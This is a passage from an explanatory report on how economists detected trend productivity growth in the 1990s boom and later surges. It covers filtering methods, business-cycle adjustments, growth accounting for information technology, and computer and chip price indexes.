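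Productivity data alone were too noisy to show whether trend growth had risen. When Kahn and Rich used only productivity and hours, the probability of high growth was still near 50 percent in mid-2002, more than six years into the boom. They added real pay per hour and consumer spending relative to hours worked. In standard growth theory, both follow the same long-run trend as productivity, because workers' pay rises with what they produce and households spend more when they expect higher incomes. Because the noise in the three series is partly independent, combining them makes the trend detectable sooner.

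With the extra series, the probability of high growth was 69 percent using revised data through the end of 1998, and passed 95 percent using revised data through the end of 1999. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich's November 2006 follow-up, repeated the exercise with the figures available each August. The 1997 data showed no sign of a change, the 1998 data showed a distinct rise in the probability, and the 1999 data were nearly conclusive.

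This was the fastest of the three methods, and Kahn and Rich say it would have given a conclusive signal within two years. But they date the switch to around 1997, and counting from 1995, the delay would have been closer to four years. They also designed the model after the boom had become obvious, so nobody had its output in 1998.

The extra sensitivity led to false alarms. The probability of a return to high growth, estimated using only the data up to each date, reached 72 percent in 1977, 82 percent in 1986 and 67 percent in 1992. With later data, it fell to 10 percent or less in each case. The model was also slow to detect a slowdown. In November 2006, well after the boom had ended, it still put the probability of low growth below 5 percent.

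The method can reach a conclusion quickly because it allows only two rates, but it would work badly if the true trend lay between them. If the trend were 2.1 percent, halfway between the two, new productivity data would on average favor neither, and the probability would fluctuate without settling.

### How slowly the experts moved

Professional estimates followed much the same path as the Kalman filter's. The table uses figures that Edge and colleagues collected from CBO, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the president.

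| January or February | CEA, % a year | CBO, % a year | Forecasters' average, % a year | Kalman filter, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1998 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1999 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 2002 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 2003 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
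| 2004 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

In 1996 the Council projected annual productivity growth of 1.2 percent through 2002, which, as Anderson and Kliesen explain, extended recent experience. The projection barely changed for three years and then rose by 0.7 percentage points in one year. Individual economists revised their estimates at a similar pace. Blinder put the trend at 1.1 percent in 1997, the average of the previous 23 years. Gordon estimated 1.85 percent in 1999, 2.25 percent in 2000 (partly because of the new accounting methods) and 2.5 percent in 2003.

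These estimates were reasonable given the data, though they seem slow to change in hindsight. A gain of about 0.10, close to the value estimated from earlier data on GDP, best reproduces the changes in the forecasters' average. Revising faster was also risky. With a gain of 0.219, the filter would have cut its estimate from 1.5 percent in 1995 to 0.8 percent in 1997, just as the boom was gathering pace.

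The experts had been just as slow to recognize bad news. The Council put the trend at 2.8 percent in 1970 and still at 2.1 percent in 1978. It cut its estimate to 1.5 percent in 1979, six years after the slowdown began.

The 2001 recession convinced many economists that the productivity boom of the 1990s was not just cyclical. Productivity growth usually weakens in a recession, but Anderson and Kliesen report that it strengthened in this one. This was more informative than another good year in an expansion would have been, because those who thought the boom was only cyclical had expected productivity growth to weaken.

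### The estimates for 2025 and 2026

These methods produce very different results when applied to the recent pickup. The Productivity Institute estimated trend growth of 2.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, the strongest since the 1997–2005 revival. It used the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which fits a smooth curve to the data by balancing closeness to the figures against changes in the curve's slope. In the middle of a series, the filter uses data from before and after each point, but at the end it has only earlier data. French objected that the filter has no good way to decide how much weight to give the newest observations, which is the problem in 2026.

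The updating rule from Edge and colleagues gives a much lower number. The calculation starts with a trend of 1.5 percent at the end of 2021, the 2007–19 average, and uses the annual growth rates for 2022 to 2025, which were −1.5, 2.1, 2.9 and 2.2 percent. With a gain of 0.115, the estimate falls to 1.2 percent after the first year and only gets back to 1.5 percent by the end of 2025. Starting from 2 percent instead, to allow for stronger growth early in the pandemic, raises the final estimate to 1.8 percent. Keeping the 1.5 percent start but nearly doubling the gain raises it to 1.7 percent. Most of the gap between these estimates and 2.5 percent comes from assumptions about how quickly trends change, which cannot be tested with the recent data.

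A comparison of averages is also inconclusive. Haver Analytics calculated growth of 2.6 percent a year from the end of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1 percent in 2013–18. The difference of 1.5 points is as large as the acceleration of the 1990s. But if annualized quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, allowing for noise in both averages. The low starting point in 2022 also inflates the difference.

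If growth continued at 2.6 percent and the old trend were known to be exactly 1.1 percent, the difference would reach two standard errors at the end of 2026. With the old trend estimated from only six years of data, the difference would not reach two standard errors until the end of 2034, or until early 2028 if quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points instead of 3.

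## Telling technology from the business cycle

Even when productivity has grown faster for several years, economists still have to find out why. Output per hour can change by several percent without any firm changing its technology. Recessions and recoveries play out over years, so a multi-year average doesn't remove their effects the way it removes quarterly noise.

### How productivity moves when technology doesn't

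Suppose 100 employees of a factory work 4,000 hours a week and make 1,000 parts. Orders fall 10 percent. The owner lays off only three people instead of ten, because finding and training replacements later would be expensive. Economists call this labor hoarding. Output per hour falls 7 percent. When orders recover, the remaining 97 employees make 1,000 parts again, and output per hour rises 11 percent from its low point. It ends up 3 percent higher than before the slump, but only because everyone is working a little harder.

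Firms also vary how long they run their machines. If a firm expands its night shift so that hours worked and machine time both rise 5 percent, output rises about 5 percent and output per hour stays the same. But the firm has bought no new machines, so the statistics show no growth in capital. With labor's share of income at 60 percent, measured inputs grow only 3 percent, and TFP appears to rise 2 percent.

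Average productivity also depends on which jobs people are doing. If restaurants and similar services account for 20 percent of hours and produce $25 an hour, while everyone else produces $75, the average is $65. If half of the service jobs then disappear, the average rises nearly 7 percent, to $69.44, though no one has become more productive. It falls back when the jobs return. Something similar happens within industries, because less skilled workers are more likely to lose their jobs in a recession. Growth accounting can correct for skills by weighting hours by wages, but simple output per hour includes the whole effect.

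Hiring mistakes add to these swings. Gordon (2004), in *Exploding Productivity Growth*, argued that firms hire too many people late in an expansion, because they expect sales to keep growing, and then hire too few for about two years. This causes a burst of productivity growth early in most recoveries, which Gordon called a "bubble". In seven recoveries from 1958 to 2003, productivity grew 2.7 percentage points a year faster than its trend in the first four quarters and 0.1 points slower over the next eight.

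### Estimating utilization

To separate these effects from technology, economists split measured TFP growth in two:

TFP growth = growth in utilization + utilization-adjusted TFP growth.

In competitive markets,

growth in utilization = (capital's share × growth in machines' working time) + (labor's share × growth in effort per hour).

In the night-shift example, machine time grows 5 percent and capital's share is 40 percent, so utilization accounts for the entire 2 percent rise in TFP and the technology residual is zero.

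Nobody measures effort, and few statistics cover machine time, so Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball estimate both from hours per worker, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes by industry. When a firm suddenly needs more output, hiring and installing equipment immediately is expensive, but it can ask its staff to stay longer, work harder or run another shift. Each of these becomes more expensive the more the firm uses it, so a firm that is minimizing its costs will do some of each, which makes longer hours a sign of harder work and heavier use of machines.

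The economists estimate the strength of this link by comparing output growth in each industry with growth in its inputs and in its hours per worker. Better technology could itself lead firms to lengthen hours, and a simple comparison would then attribute some of technology's effect on output to utilization. The economists therefore use only the changes in inputs and hours that they can trace to events unrelated to technology, such as oil price changes, military buildups and surprises in monetary policy. Basu, Fernald and Shapiro (2000) estimate in *Productivity Growth in the 1990s* that a 1 percent rise in hours per worker goes with extra output of 0.74 percent in durable-goods manufacturing and 1.33 percent outside manufacturing, beyond what the added hours would normally produce.

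The San Francisco Fed publishes a quarterly series based on this method. In *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, Fernald (2014) takes the industry coefficients, which come from annual data, and applies them to quarterly hours per worker after removing movements that last more than eight years. A weighted average across industries gives the growth in utilization, and subtracting it from TFP growth leaves the adjusted figure. The San Francisco Fed bases its cautious view of the recent pickup partly on this series.

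The adjustment is useful but imprecise. The standard error on the coefficient outside manufacturing is 0.55, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 2.4. The estimate also depends on what counts as a normal workweek. Hours per worker in the private sector fell gradually until about 1990 and then leveled off, and Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the trend after that is quite uncertain. If the assumed trend outside manufacturing is wrong by 0.3 percent a year, or about six minutes on a 34-hour week, estimated utilization growth there is wrong by at least 0.4 percentage points.

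Even with a perfect estimate of utilization, the quarterly residual would still include other nontechnological parts of TFP, such as economies of scale, because the detailed industry data needed to remove them arrive only once a year and with a long delay. The method also assumes that hours and effort keep moving together as they did in the past. If salaried staff have less to do but their recorded hours stay the same, the utilization estimate won't capture the drop in effort, and some of the later recovery will look like better technology.

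### Two estimates for the late 1990s

Gordon gave the most prominent cyclical explanation of the boom. Falling unemployment showed that output was growing faster than it could in the long run, and hours usually lag behind output. Gordon used data back to the 1950s to estimate how hours respond when output departs from its trend, then found the productivity trend that best fitted 1995–99. He counted productivity growth above that trend as cyclical.

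In *Was the Economy of the 1990s a New One?*, presented at a Senate Budget Committee briefing in June 2000, Gordon (2000) attributed 0.54 points of the 2.82 percent annual productivity growth since late 1995 to the business cycle. The 1972–95 trend had been 1.47 percent, so by this estimate the cycle accounted for 40 percent of the acceleration. With another year of data, Gordon lowered the estimate to 0.40 points, or 28 percent of the acceleration, and called the revival mostly structural.

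In *Five Puzzles in the Behavior of Productivity, Investment, and Innovation*, Gordon (2004) used the Hodrick–Prescott filter to estimate the trend for 1995–99 twice from the same vintage of data, once using data through the end of 1999 and once using data through the end of 2003.

| Estimate | Actual growth, % a year | Trend, % a year | Cyclical part, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000, for 1995–99 | 2.82 | 2.28 | 0.54 |
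| February 2002, for 1995–2000 | 2.86 | 2.46 | 0.40 |
| 2004, for 1995–99, using data to 1999 | 2.35 | 1.81 | 0.54 |
| 2004, for 1995–99, using data to 2003 | 2.35 | 2.08 | 0.27 |

The figures for 1995–99 are identical in the last two rows. Fast growth after 1999 raised the estimated trend for the earlier years, which removed half of the cyclical effect. In *Exploding Productivity Growth*, Gordon went further and withdrew the claim that productivity had been above trend in the late 1990s, but maintained that the claim had been defensible given the data available at the time. Gordon also thought that part of the later surge was temporary. If so, that part had helped raise the estimated trend, and the withdrawal may have gone too far.

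A simpler way to limit the influence of the business cycle is to compare growth between similar points in it. Gordon calculated average productivity growth between quarters in which unemployment was at the level consistent with steady inflation. Growth was 1.48 percent a year from 1987 to 1994 and 2.11 percent from 1994 to mid-2001, an acceleration of only about 0.6 percentage points. The second period, though, includes the slow growth of 1995 and leaves out the surge after mid-2001.

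Basu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Gordon's first estimate. They started with measured TFP growth in the private sector and removed the effects of utilization, installing new capital, and shifts between industries.

| Private sector, % a year | 1990–95 | 1995–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured TFP growth | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Part due to utilization | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Part due to the cost of installing capital | −0.2 | −0.6 |
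| Part due to reallocation and scale | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Technology (measured growth minus the three parts) | 1.2 | 3.1 |

Utilization added slightly less to growth in the second period than in the first, so it can't explain the acceleration. It had added about half a point a year in 1992–94, as the economy recovered from recession. After that, firms had time to hire people and buy equipment, so they no longer needed to work their existing staff and machines so hard. Data in Gordon's own later paper support this account. Capacity utilization fell from 83.6 percent in 1995 to 82.7 percent in 2000, even as output rose relative to its trend.

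The installation correction is more debatable. When a firm installs a new computer system, some employees spend time setting it up instead of producing goods or services for sale, so measured output grows more slowly while investment is rising. Basu and colleagues took the size of this cost from earlier research rather than estimating it from the 1990s data. The correction accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9-point acceleration in technology they found. They also said better measurement of the mix of capital might remove about 0.4 points, while a correction for workers' skills would probably add some back. But with the utilization correction alone, TFP growth still rises from 1.0 to 2.4 percent a year.

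Later events favor the estimate by Basu and colleagues over Gordon's first one. Productivity growth stayed high until 2004, and firms can't make people work harder every year for nearly a decade. But the faster improvement in technology in 1995–99 didn't show how long that pace would last. Basu and colleagues said that their method offered no evidence either way, and that answers could not be definitive until more time had passed. *Technology and Productivity Growth* (2001), a summary for general readers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, was less guarded, stating that the strong growth "was in fact attributable to accelerating technical change".

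### The test of 2001

At first the 2001 recession seemed to confirm the view that the boom was cyclical. The government reported that productivity had fallen at a 1.2 percent annual rate in the first quarter of 2001, the sharpest drop in more than seven years. Alan Greenspan had recently cited continued growth during the slowdown as evidence for a new economy. In a newspaper column that June, Weisbrot (2001) replied that the latest figures were very different, and suggested that the productivity revolution might have been a mirage.

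That conclusion, drawn from one quarter, was wrong. Productivity growth strengthened through the recession even though, as Gordon pointed out, technology investment collapsed. Most economists took this as proof that the trend had risen. DeLong reported in *Productivity Growth in the 2000s* (2003) that nearly all observers agreed on what caused the speedup.

The recession was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the relationship between productivity and the business cycle had changed. Fernald and Wang (2016), in *Why Has the Cyclicality of Productivity Changed?*, found that US productivity used to rise in booms and fall in recessions, but that after the mid-1980s labor productivity tended to move against the cycle. The main reason was that utilization varied less. If firms lay off workers promptly instead of keeping them on with too little to do, output per hour need not fall in a recession.

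Strong productivity growth in the 2001 recession counted against the idea that more intensive use of workers and machines had produced the whole boom, but it was much less useful for estimating the new trend. Evidence of this was already available in 2001. When Gordon estimated an equation from the whole postwar record, productivity growth in the 2001 recession was 1.25 points a year higher than the equation predicted. It had also been 0.92 points higher than predicted in the 1990–91 recession, in the middle of the decades of slow trend growth.

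### Rising output and falling hours, 2001–04

The recovery was even harder to interpret. From the second quarter of 2001 to the second quarter of 2003, nonfarm productivity grew 4.5 percent a year, while GDP grew only 2.2 percent. In the corresponding two years around the previous recession, productivity had grown 1.95 percent a year and GDP 1.3 percent. Productivity growth was about 2.6 points faster in the later period, but GDP growth was only 0.9 points faster. Much of that difference came from weak employment.

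Output per hour can rise as hours fall for more than one reason. New technology can let a firm meet the same demand with fewer people, in which case the gain should last. A worried firm can also cut staff and work the remaining employees harder, but this will stop raising productivity growth once the firm starts hiring again.

Gordon thought the surge was partly a normal recovery bubble. In the first four quarters after the recession, productivity grew 2.8 points faster than trend, close to the average for earlier recoveries. But the equation that had, on average, accounted for nearly all of the earlier bursts predicted only 0.8 points of this one. The equation also assumes that any underhiring in a recovery makes up for earlier overhiring, so the surge of 2002–03 led to an estimate of heavy overhiring in 2000. Gordon acknowledged that there was no sign of this in that year's productivity.

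Gordon attributed the other 2 points mainly to unusually harsh cost cutting. Reported profits at S&P 500 companies rose 70 percent between early 1998 and early 2000, helped by accounting tricks, then fell by more than half within a year. Executives whose pay depended on stock options had strong reasons to cut jobs. Gordon suggested that firms could do this without losing output because they were starting to benefit from the reorganization and training that had accompanied their computer purchases in the 1990s. Moving some work abroad may also have contributed, since it removes more hours than value added from the domestic figures.

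Gordon concluded that a substantial part of the growth in 2002–03 was unsustainable, but that the trend had risen to about 3 percent. For mid-2003, the smoothest version of the Hodrick–Prescott filter gave a trend of 2.35 percent, Gordon's preferred version gave 2.76 percent, and a Kalman filter that allowed for the business cycle gave 3.38 percent. Growth did slow, as Gordon expected, but to 1.7 percent a year in 2004–07, well below all of these estimates.

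### The surges of 2009–10 and 2020–22

In Bureau of Labor Statistics data, nonfarm productivity grew more than 3 percent in both 2009 and 2010. Output fell in 2009, but employers cut hours by considerably more. In 2010 output recovered about 3 percent with almost no increase in hours. Once employers began hiring, hours grew about as fast as output in 2011, and productivity hardly rose. Someone who extrapolated from 2009–10 would have predicted a second boom, but productivity growth that decade was among the slowest on record.

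The 2020 surge came much more from a change in the mix of jobs. The pandemic closed restaurants, hotels and shops, where output per hour is low, while many better-paid employees kept working from home. Partly because of this shift, as in the restaurant example above, average output per hour rose more than 4 percent that year. Growth slowed to about 2 percent in 2021 as the closed businesses rehired, and in 2022 productivity fell because hours grew faster than output. Productivity remained higher than in 2019, but the 2020 growth rate did not predict growth in the years that followed.

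## Crediting the 1990s boom to information technology

By 2001 most economists believed that the business cycle alone did not explain the boom, and many gave most of the credit to information technology (IT). Their evidence came mainly from growth accounting, which can separately estimate the gains from giving workers more computers and the gains from making computers and chips more efficiently. Any other benefit of IT, such as the gains from reorganizing a business around its computers, is counted in the remaining productivity growth.

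### The equation with IT shown separately

Growth accounting needs a weight for each input, and economists use the input's share of income. Suppose a firm rents its computers. It keeps adding them until the last one produces just enough to cover its rent, so 1 percent more computers adds output worth 1 percent of the firm's computer rent. As a percentage of total output, that is 1 percent times computers' share of income. In competitive markets the same reasoning applies to other capital and to labor, so for the whole economy

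output growth = (s₁ × growth of IT capital) + (s₂ × growth of other capital) + (s₃ × growth of hours and labor composition) + TFP growth,

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the income shares of IT capital, other capital and labor. The shares add up to one, so subtracting hours growth from the left side is the same as subtracting it from the growth of each input on the right:

labor productivity growth = (s₁ × growth of IT capital per hour) + (s₂ × growth of other capital per hour) + (s₃ × growth of labor composition) + TFP growth.

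If IT capital earns 6 percent of income and IT capital per hour grows 15 percent a year, IT capital deepening adds 0.06 × 15, or 0.9 percentage points, to annual labor productivity growth. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, by Federal Reserve economists Oliner and Sichel (2000), estimated a similar contribution of 0.94 points for 1996–99.

Most firms own their computers, so economists have to estimate what renting them would cost. The rent must cover a normal return on the money invested, wear and obsolescence, and the fall in the price of computers while the firm owns them. For personal computers in 1997, Oliner and Sichel put these at about 4, 30 and 34 percent, so $1,000 worth of PCs had to earn $680 a year. A small stock of IT can therefore have a large weight in capital services. In *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000), Jorgenson and Stiroh calculated that IT made up only 3.4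 percent of the value of tangible capital in 1998 but provided 11.2 percent of capital's services.

The method assumes that computers were worth what firms paid for them. If companies bought too many, economists would credit the computers with output they never produced, and the TFP remainder would be too low by the same amount. Studies of individual firms offer a partial check. *Do We Have a "New" Macroeconomy?* (DeLong 2002) cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and coauthors that found typical returns on computers and networks of more than 50 percent a year. But if that return is measured before subtracting depreciation and falling prices, a PC earning 50 percent would have lost money.

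Oliner and Sichel split TFP growth by industry in a similar way, multiplying each industry's TFP growth by its sales as a share of nonfarm business output. For 1996–99 this gave about 0.2 points for computer makers (1.3 percent of output × 16 percent growth), 0.4 points for chip makers (0.9 percent × 45 percent) and 0.6 points for all other industries (98.7 percent × 0.6 percent). Two industries with about 2 percent of output between them accounted for half of all TFP growth. The shares total slightly more than 100 percent because chips count both as the chip makers' product and as part of the computers that contain them. This overlap is deliberate, since better chip making saves resources that the economy can use elsewhere.

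### How the estimates changed

The first studies of this kind found that computers contributed little to growth. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, recount that Oliner and Sichel estimated in 1994 that computers contributed 0.21 percentage points of the 2.27 percent annual output growth in 1980–92. Jorgenson and Stiroh's 1995 estimate for 1985–92 was 0.15 points. Computers accounted for less than 1 percent of the cost of all inputs, so even very fast growth in their number could not add much to output growth.

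Five years later the same economists, using much the same method, put IT at the center of the boom. They had widened their definition of IT to include communications equipment, as well as software, which the national accounts now counted as investment. But computer hardware alone also contributed more to output growth, 0.62 percentage points in 1996–99 compared with 0.24 in 1991–95. Computers had become a larger part of the economy, and firms were adding them faster.

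The table compares Oliner and Sichel's February 2000 estimates with later ones by Jorgenson and colleagues, who use a broader measure of output that includes the services of housing and household durables.

| Points a year | Oliner and Sichel, 1991–95 | Oliner and Sichel, 1996–99 | Jorgenson and colleagues, 1973–95 | Jorgenson and colleagues, 1995–2000 | Jorgenson and colleagues, 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
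| Labor productivity growth | 1.61 | 2.66 | 1.49 | 2.70 | 3.09 |
| IT capital deepening | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Other capital deepening | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Labor composition | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| TFP in IT production | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| TFP elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.77 |

Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to IT, counting only the chips that went into computers. Including all chips raises this to nearly four-fifths, the same share that Jorgenson and colleagues found for 1995–2000. Jorgenson and Stiroh found that labor productivity growth rose by one percentage point between 1990–95 and 1995–98, to 2.4 percent. According to the retrospective, their estimates for 1995–98 imply contributions of about 0.7 points from IT capital deepening, 0.64 from TFP in IT production, and about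 0.3 from TFP elsewhere.

IT's share of productivity growth differs from its share of the acceleration in that growth. Jorgenson and colleagues estimate that IT accounted for 43 percent of productivity growth even in the slow years of 1973–95. A technology can therefore account for much of an economy's productivity growth without causing a boom.

The case for IT is much weaker in the second half of the boom. Productivity grew faster after 2000 than before, but IT contributed less, and it accounted for only 24 percent of the speedup relative to 1973–95. Part of the difference came from other capital deepening, but business investment was roughly flat in 2000–05, and capital per hour rose because hours fell. The rest came mainly from TFP outside IT production, which nobody could explain with confidence. It may have included delayed gains from the computers of the 1990s. Jorgenson and colleagues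 cite research linking TFP growth in individual industries to their earlier growth in IT capital, but they also list cyclical effects, stronger competition and unrelated technical progress as possible causes.

The estimates also depend on assumptions about how computers affect production. Oliner and Sichel compared four estimates of how much computer hardware contributed to output growth in the late 1990s. Their own was 0.58 percentage points for 1996–98, while Karl Whelan, who assumed that old computers stay fully productive until firms scrap them, put it at 0.82. Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimate was 0.36, partly because they used a broader measure of output. Michael Kiley assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's work and got minus 0.27 points for 1985–98. Oliner and Sichel objected that old computer systems also need plenty of support and training, which Kiley's approach treats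 as costs of the investment boom. His result still shows that even the sign of the estimate depends on how large the disruptions are.

None of these figures measures how much slower productivity would have grown without computers. Firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment. Jorgenson and Stiroh found that investment outside IT fell as a share of output in the late 1990s, so some of the gain from IT capital replaced gains from other investment. But cheap computers may also have made possible some of the improvements that economists count as TFP elsewhere in the economy.

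The internet had probably contributed little to productivity growth by 1999. Blinder had reported the theory that computers would not pay off for businesses until the internet connected them. Oliner and Sichel took a generous estimate of online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online had cut costs by 10 percent. The saving came to $15 billion, or 0.2 percent of nonfarm business output, which is less than 0.1 percentage points a year when spread over four years. The calculation leaves out gains from email and from networks within companies, but it suggests that online sales did not drive the first years of the boom.

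### What a computer costs

All these estimates depend on price indexes. If the index for computers falls too slowly, statisticians undercount the computers firms are adding. Computer prices are hard to track because the product keeps changing. Holdway, in *Quality-Adjusting Computer Prices in the Producer Price Index*, an overview from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, describes a typical $2,200 desktop computer from 1993 with a 33-megahertz processor, 8 megabytes of memory and a 210-megabyte hard drive. A comparison of price tags would show no change by 1998, even though the same $2,200 could then buy a 450-megahertz processor, 128 megabytes of memory and an 8,000-megabyte hard drive.

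A quality-adjusted price index measures the price of a computer of constant quality. One way to build it is to track the price of the same model for as long as it is on sale. Another is hedonic regression, which estimates from the prices of many models how much buyers pay for each feature. In Holdway's example, a producer adds 32 megabytes of memory to a $1,500 computer without raising the price. At the regression's estimate of $1.686 a megabyte, the extra memory is worth $53.95, so the Bureau records a price cut of that amount, about 3.6 percent.

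Adjusted for quality, the price of business computers fell about 15 percent a year in 1990–95 and 28 percent a year in 1995–98, according to Jorgenson and Stiroh. Official software prices fell only about 2 percent a year in 1995–98, but for nearly two-thirds of software spending, statisticians had in effect assumed that programmers' productivity never rose.

Jorgenson and Stiroh tried two alternative sets of prices for software and communications equipment, one falling moderately faster than the official prices and one falling rapidly. Faster price declines raise measured investment, which raises both measured output and measured capital.

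| Price assumption | Labor productivity growth, 1990–95, % a year | Labor productivity growth, 1995–98, % a year | Acceleration, points | TFP growth, 1995–98, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official prices | 1.37 | 2.37 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Moderate decline | 1.52 | 2.53 | 1.01 | 0.93 |
| Rapid decline | 1.65 | 2.72 | 1.07 | 0.85 |

The alternatives raise productivity growth by up to a third of a percentage point in the later period and almost as much in the earlier one, so the acceleration hardly changes. A constant bias in prices makes growth look too low but doesn't hide or create a boom. A bias that changes over time is a greater danger because it can do either.

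### Inferring progress from falling chip prices

Chip makers' output and inputs are hard to measure directly, so Oliner and Sichel inferred their TFP growth from prices. Suppose the wages and other costs a chip maker pays rise 2 percent in a year, while the quality-adjusted price of its chips falls 40 percent. To keep the same profit margin, it must produce 1.02 ÷ 0.60, or 1.7 times, as much from each unit of input. In general,

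Total factor productivity (TFP) growth in chip making equals TFP growth elsewhere, minus the difference between the growth of chip prices and the growth of other prices, plus an adjustment for differences in input costs.

Inferring technical progress from falling chip prices fails if profit margins change. A price war or a slump in demand could cut prices without any technical progress, and Asia's economic crisis did reduce demand for chips in 1997–98. Oliner and Sichel checked for this by looking at the profits of Intel, the largest producer. Its net income averaged 25 percent of sales in 1996–99, up from 20 percent in 1990–95, so shrinking margins don't seem to explain the falling prices. They called this evidence "far from definitive".

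Estimates of production costs also support the inference. *An Alternative Methodology* (Holdway 2001) reproduces an industry analyst's figures for Intel's Pentium chip. When Intel shrank the chip's smallest features from 0.80 to 0.35 microns, the cost of processing a silicon wafer rose from $1,900 to $3,000, but the number of working chips per wafer rose from 24 to 194. The total cost of a chip fell from $111 to $40. Progress may also have sped up around the start of the boom. Jorgenson and colleagues report that in 1995 chip makers began releasing new generations every two years instead of every three.

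The chip price data, however, had a serious flaw, because a major part of the computer-processor market did not supply prices to the Bureau of Labor Statistics before 1997. The bureau's microprocessor index therefore mostly tracked the prices of chips for phones, cars and other products, and of chips from small computer-chip makers. In January 1997 the bureau began using published prices for the missing part, which was about 85 percent of the market. Holdway compares the old index with one from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which had bought better price data. Between 1984 and 1996, the old index fell 2.9 percent a year, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis index fell 35.3 percent a year.

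An analyst who used the Bureau of Labor Statistics index without knowing this would have seen chip prices start to fall sharply in 1997. If true prices had been falling 35 percent a year all along, TFP growth in chip making would have seemed to jump by about 40 points (in logarithms, as in these studies). With chip output at 0.9 percent of the economy, chip makers' contribution to TFP growth would have seemed to rise by nearly 0.4 points, slightly more than the entire increase Jorgenson and colleagues found for TFP in IT production.

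Anderson and Kliesen warned that such a change in sampling could distort the leading studies, and asked whether those studies would have reached the same conclusion if chip prices had fallen as fast in 1993–97 as they did afterward. The danger is smaller than they suggested. Oliner and Sichel calculated total TFP growth from data on output and inputs before dividing it among industries. An error in chip prices alone would give chip makers too much credit and other industries too little, but it would not create an acceleration in the total. Oliner and Sichel also used the Federal Reserve's internal estimates of chip prices, which may not have had the same break.

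Price indexes can also make technological progress seem to slow. *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors* (2018) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' microprocessor price index fell 38 percent a year in 2000–09 but only 4 percent a year in 2010–14. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, point out that processors kept improving rapidly. Intel had stopped cutting the list prices of older chips when newer ones came out, so an index that tracked each model's price missed much of the improvement.

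### Had the rest of the economy sped up?

Gordon accepted that computer makers had become far more productive but doubted that anyone else had. Anderson and Kliesen recall his claim that productivity had not accelerated in nearly 90 percent of the economy. His argument began with arithmetic that Oliner and Sichel reproduce. In 1972–95, computer manufacturing was 0.9 percent of nonfarm business output and its labor productivity grew 25.1 percent a year, which contributed 0.23 percentage points to overall growth. In 1995–99, its share was 1.5 percent and its productivity growth 35.1 percent, for a contribution of 0.53 points. The increase of 0.3 points matched Gordon's estimate of the whole rise in trend growth, based on data available in mid-1999 and adjusted for the business cycle.

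If this was right, businesses had spent billions on computers with no visible effect on their trend productivity growth. Blinder noted that it would still have been a technology boom of a kind, since few industries belonged more clearly to the "new economy" than computer manufacturing. But the boom would have depended entirely on continued rapid progress in one small industry.

The revised accounts of October 1999 undermined the claim within months. With the new data, Gordon's estimate of the rise in trend growth increased to 0.5 percentage points, while the contribution of computer makers stayed at 0.3. That left 0.2 points for the rest of the economy, even after the cyclical adjustment that Gordon later withdrew.

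Even so, Jorgenson and Stiroh agreed with part of Gordon's argument. They found that IT producers accounted for much of the gain in TFP, and that finance and other services had slow productivity growth despite investing heavily in computers. They saw little evidence of spillovers from computers to the industries that used them. But a bank that gets just enough extra output from its computers to pay for them raises its labor productivity through capital deepening, without any rise in TFP. The absence of TFP gains among computer users was therefore evidence against extraordinary returns to computers, but it didn't show that computers were useless.

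Industry data offered a better test. If using computers had raised productivity, productivity growth should have increased more in industries that relied on them heavily than in the rest. A general economic upswing would have lifted both groups, so comparing them removes some of the effect of the business cycle. Stiroh (2002) made this comparison in *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* and found larger gains in the industries that used IT most intensively. Together with IT producers, these industries accounted for virtually all of the acceleration. The comparison can't rule out that industries with good prospects for other reasons also bought more computers.

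Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth studied services, where earlier data had shown stagnation. Using revised figures, they found that labor productivity in services had grown about as fast as in the whole economy since 1995. Anderson and Kliesen point out that the revisions reversed Triplett and Bosworth's earlier findings, as well as Stiroh's. In the revised data, services contributed more than manufacturing to productivity growth after 2000.

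In 2001 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, also found that the boom was concentrated, but in different parts of the economy. Six industries accounted for nearly all of the net acceleration: retailing, wholesaling, securities trading, telecommunications, computer manufacturing and semiconductors. Elsewhere, small gains and losses roughly canceled out. In retailing, Walmart's large stores and efficient distribution had given it a big lead, and its competitors had to copy its methods or lose customers. Those methods relied on computers to track goods, but also on store size, purchasing and the organization of work. Growth accounting can measure how many computers retailers bought, but it can't determine how much of the gain retailers would have made without the computers.

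### The same technology in Europe

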